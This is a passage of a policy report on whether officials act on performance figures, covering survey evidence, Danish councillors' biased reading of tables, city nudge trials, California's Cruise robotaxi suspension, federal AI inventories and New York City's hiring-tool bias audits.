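The surveys are more useful for finding out which managers use data. Some agencies hold regular reviews, where leaders go through the figures for a goal and ask what to do about them. In GAO's 2020 survey, managers whose programs were subject to these reviews to a "very great extent" scored 4.33 on the index, compared with 3.21 for those whose programs had none. Only 42% of managers were at least somewhat familiar with their agency's reviews.

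Moynihan and Lavertu found more use of data where leaders seemed committed to results, where colleagues regularly discussed the figures, and where managers could tell what action a measure called for. They warn that reviews meant mainly to assign blame can make people defensive. The GPRA Modernization Act of 2010 required quarterly reviews of agencies' main goals. Kroll and Moynihan (2021), in *Tools of Control?*, found that this law, unlike the earlier reforms, was associated with purposeful use. GAO's *Government Performance Management* (2026) collected the views of 14 former officials and specialists on goals that several agencies share. Some said that agencies made the most progress on these goals when senior leaders paid attention, and that clear roles and dedicated money helped.

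Nearly all of this evidence comes from people describing their own workplaces. A manager who believes that good managers use data may report using it, attending reviews and having committed leaders, and these answers would be correlated even if the reviews changed nothing. GAO did not check the answers against anything else. English hospitals reported much better waiting times than their patients did, and managers could also describe their own habits too favorably.

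An agency can log who downloads its data, but Moynihan points out that one look by a senior official can matter more than dozens of visits by other staff. Download records are still useful in experiments. In one that Moynihan describes, school principals were more likely to download performance data when they had more authority over hiring and when the data included comparisons they found useful. The experiment is better evidence than a survey because it recorded what the principals did, and it suggests that people look for numbers when they have the power to act on them.

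### How politicians read a table

Officials who do look at a number may still misread it. In *Role of Evidence in Politics*, Baekgaard and colleagues invited all 2,445 members of Denmark's city councils to take a survey in 2014, and 954 did. Some of them saw a table about two fictitious schools and were asked which performed better. The first had 107 satisfied parents and 32 dissatisfied, and the second had 47 and 9. The second performed better, with 84% of parents satisfied compared with 77%, but councillors had to calculate the percentages to see this, because the first school had more than twice as many satisfied parents.

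When the schools were labelled A and B, about three quarters of councillors chose correctly, whatever their politics. Other councillors saw the same figures with one school labelled public and the other private, a subject on which Danish parties disagree. Councillors whose views the figures supported most were right 84–98% of the time, compared with 38–61% for those whose views the figures contradicted most. These ranges include results from a second version of the test, about road maintenance, in which one of the two comparisons was not statistically significant. A sample of 1,006 ordinary Danes showed a similar bias.

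More evidence did not narrow the gap between councillors with opposing views. In a third test, councillors saw success rates for one, three or five kinds of medical rehabilitation, and the same provider did better on all of them. When the private provider was better, the gap in correct answers between its strongest supporters and strongest opponents grew from 28 percentage points with one line in the table to 50 with five. Most of the growth came from supporters, who read the table correctly more often, while opponents changed little. When the public provider was better, the change in the gap was not statistically significant.

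The councillors had nothing at stake and knew the figures were invented. Some may have relied on their existing beliefs about public and private schools, which is reasonable in real life, although the survey instructions were to judge only from the table. Officials at work can also ask an analyst to calculate the rates. Still, many reports about AI, like these tables, give raw counts for two organisations of different sizes, and legislators often have strong opinions about AI companies. Printing the rate beside the count would spare readers the arithmetic, though Baekgaard and colleagues didn't test whether that reduces the bias.

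Political judgement can also limit the influence of numbers that officials read correctly. According to Moynihan, PART's grades affected the budgets that President Bush requested, but the evidence that Congress followed those requests is less clear.

### Trials that cities ran and then ignored

Results should be easiest to use when a government helped design the study, the change is cheap and nobody objects to it. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) examines a case close to these conditions. Between 2015 and 2019, 30 American cities ran 73 randomised trials with a team of behavioural scientists. Most tested small changes to letters and other messages, for example to get more people to pay their bills on time. The researchers later asked 67 city departments whether they had adopted the new versions.

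The cities had adopted the tested messages in 27% of cases, or about 20 of the 73. The strength of the evidence did little to predict which ones they adopted. They adopted 25% of the messages that had done worse than the old version in the trial (Collins, 2024, *The illusion of evidence-based nudges*). The best predictor was whether the trial had changed a message the city already sent or created a new one. To change a monthly reminder, someone only has to replace the text, but a new reminder needs a budget, a mailing list and a person to send it. DellaVigna and colleagues call this organisational inertia.

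With only about 20 adoptions, the study could have missed a moderate effect of the evidence. It also concerns letters, and an official may think harder about a dangerous product. But the result makes it doubtful that agencies will act on AI figures just because the figures are good. It also suggests putting a new number into a decision that the agency already makes on a schedule, such as renewing a permit.

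### California and Cruise

California's handling of Cruise is the clearest case of a regulator stopping an AI system, and no statistic seems to have prompted the state to act. In August 2023, state regulators allowed Cruise to run paid robotaxis around the clock in San Francisco. Within days its cars had blocked emergency responders, frozen at intersections and collided with a fire truck. According to the California State Assembly, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. The DMV considered either step too drastic and persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet.

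On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and fled, and the impact threw the pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then moved again and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, after claims that Cruise had paused the video of the crash before the dragging, and Cruise never got them back. The DMV's only other action of this kind, against the self-driving company Pony.ai in 2021, also followed a single crash, in which a test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign. The Assembly's account mentions no crash rate or disengagement figure in either decision.

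The DMV had little good data to act on. San Francisco officials had warned months earlier that emergency calls captured only a fraction of the times robotaxis blocked streets, since most of these stops happened late at night when few people were around. A single severe crash can also justify action. The missing video probably mattered even more than the injury, because it gave the DMV reason to doubt whatever else Cruise told it.

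The lack of milder powers raised the amount of evidence the DMV needed. Suppose that suspending a fleet would prevent $20 million of harm if the cars are dangerous, and would cost $10 million whether or not they are. Suspension is worthwhile only if

*chance that the fleet is dangerous > 10 ÷ 20 = 50%*

If halving the fleet halves both the harm and the cost, the DMV still needs to be 50% sure that the cars are dangerous. A restriction aimed at the problem requires less certainty. Keeping the cars away from fire stations and off the busiest streets might prevent $8 million of harm and cost $1 million, so it would be worthwhile once the chance of danger passed 12.5%. A regulator that can impose such restrictions can act on weaker evidence, such as a bad quarter.

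Since April 2026, the DMV has been able to limit how many cars a company runs and where, when and in what weather they drive, or to require a person in the car. A company can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data showing that it has fixed the problem. The new reports on immobilizations, system failures and hard braking could help the DMV decide when to use these powers, but the Assembly's paper doesn't describe any level at which the DMV must use them.

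Another new number may turn out to be less useful. Since January 2026, police who see a driverless car break a traffic law have been able to issue the company a notice of noncompliance. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. But the police don't have to send the DMV a copy, so the DMV may not notice if a company fails to forward one. A simple fix would be for the police to send copies directly. The notices also carry no set penalty, and the Assembly's paper says it is unclear what the DMV will do with them.

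### Federal lists of AI systems

An executive order from December 2020 requires most US federal agencies to publish a yearly inventory of the ways they use AI. The public can learn from these inventories that a system exists, which is necessary before anyone can ask whether it works. The length of an inventory, like a ban total, also depends on how hard staff search and what they count as one use.

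In a review published in December 2023, GAO found that 20 of 23 agencies had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI. Only five of the 20 had given complete information about every use. The other 15 inventories had gaps or errors, and two included uses that turned out not to be AI. A few months later, GAO found the same problem at the Department of Homeland Security. The department's inventory listed two uses of AI for cybersecurity, but officials said that one of them wasn't AI. The department's process for reviewing entries did not confirm that each one was AI.

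The lists have grown quickly. At 11 agencies that GAO examined in 2025, listed uses rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, and generative AI uses rose from 32 to 282. These counts show that agencies were adopting chatbots and similar tools, but they don't measure how many people the tools affected or how often the tools made mistakes.

An entry's label has more potential to change a decision than the number of entries on the list. In 2024, the White House budget office told agencies to stop using any AI that affected people's rights or safety unless it met minimum safeguards, such as testing and continued monitoring, though it allowed extensions and waivers. The Trump administration replaced this policy in 2025 but kept a similar rule for "high-impact" AI, so that label still has consequences. But the agency that wants to keep using a system also makes the first decision about whether the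 label applies, much as English control rooms decided which ambulance calls counted as urgent. Someone outside the agency would need to check a sample of the unlabeled entries for systems that should have the label.

### New York City's hiring ratios

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires something closer to a measure of harm. An employer that uses certain automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, publish a summary and notify candidates in the city. For a tool that selects people, the main result is the impact ratio:

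*impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group*

If a tool passes 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, following federal guidelines from 1978. The ratio doesn't grow with the number of applicants, so it passes the second test from the start of this report. But it only partly measures unfairness. A tool that selected people at random would score close to 1, and a low ratio could reflect differences between the applicants as well as bias in the tool.

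The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can comply by publishing a ratio of 0.3 but may break the law by publishing nothing. A low ratio could still help someone bring a discrimination case under other laws, which gives employers a reason to decide that this law doesn't cover their tool. That is fairly easy to do, because the law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and the employer is the first to decide whether its tool does.

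In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. They found no audit report for about 95% of the employers, but this doesn't show how many broke the law, because many may not have used a tool it covers. Job applicants and other outsiders can't tell which ones did. The ratios in the 18 reports may also look better than the ratios for unreported tools, since employers with good results have less reason to withhold them.

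The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025, the New York State comptroller published an audit of this enforcement. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The auditors also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and 75% never reached the right department. Applicants also have to know that a tool was used before they can complain about it, and few employers had posted the notice that would tell them. The small number of complaints was therefore a very poor sign of how well employers were complying.

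Local Law 144 required employers to publish a ratio that is reasonably close to the harm it concerns, but the ratio had little chance of changing a decision by the city. The department had to check whether employers had published the ratio, and nobody was responsible for responding if it was bad.

### What makes a number usable

Immobilizations are one example of how a regulator could use reported numbers better. Suppose a normal robotaxi fleet blocks emergency vehicles four times per million miles, and the DMV announces that it will respond whenever a company reports eight or more cases in a million miles. A normal fleet would reach eight by chance about 5% of the time, while a fleet twice as bad would stay below eight about 45% of the time. If the DMV instead looked at three million miles and set the level at 18, it would have about the same share of false alarms but miss the worse fleet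 only about 9% of the time. However, it would have to wait longer to respond, which would be hard to defend if someone could die in the meantime.

The right level also depends on what happens when a company reaches it. A false alarm rate of 5% is tolerable if the DMV first asks for records or closes a few streets to the company's cars, but far too high if it automatically suspends the permit. For the most severe harms, such as a car dragging a pedestrian, the level should be a single event, because more people would be hurt before there were enough events to estimate a reliable rate.

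With a fixed level, a company can aim to report seven cases and stop improving. The DMV can reduce this problem by checking the reports against fire departments' own records, which would include some of the cases a company had left out. The DMV should also remain free to act when the number of cases is below the level. The level is mainly meant to make a named official decide what to do and explain the decision, so that a bad number can't be filed and ignored, as the New York ratios could be.

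California's incident reports for frontier AI have no such level attached, and SB 53 gives the office that receives them no power to restrict a model. *Trust but Verify* lists how to triage incident information as one of the choices California makes at the start of implementation. The state could begin by deciding who must read each report and which reports the developer must answer.
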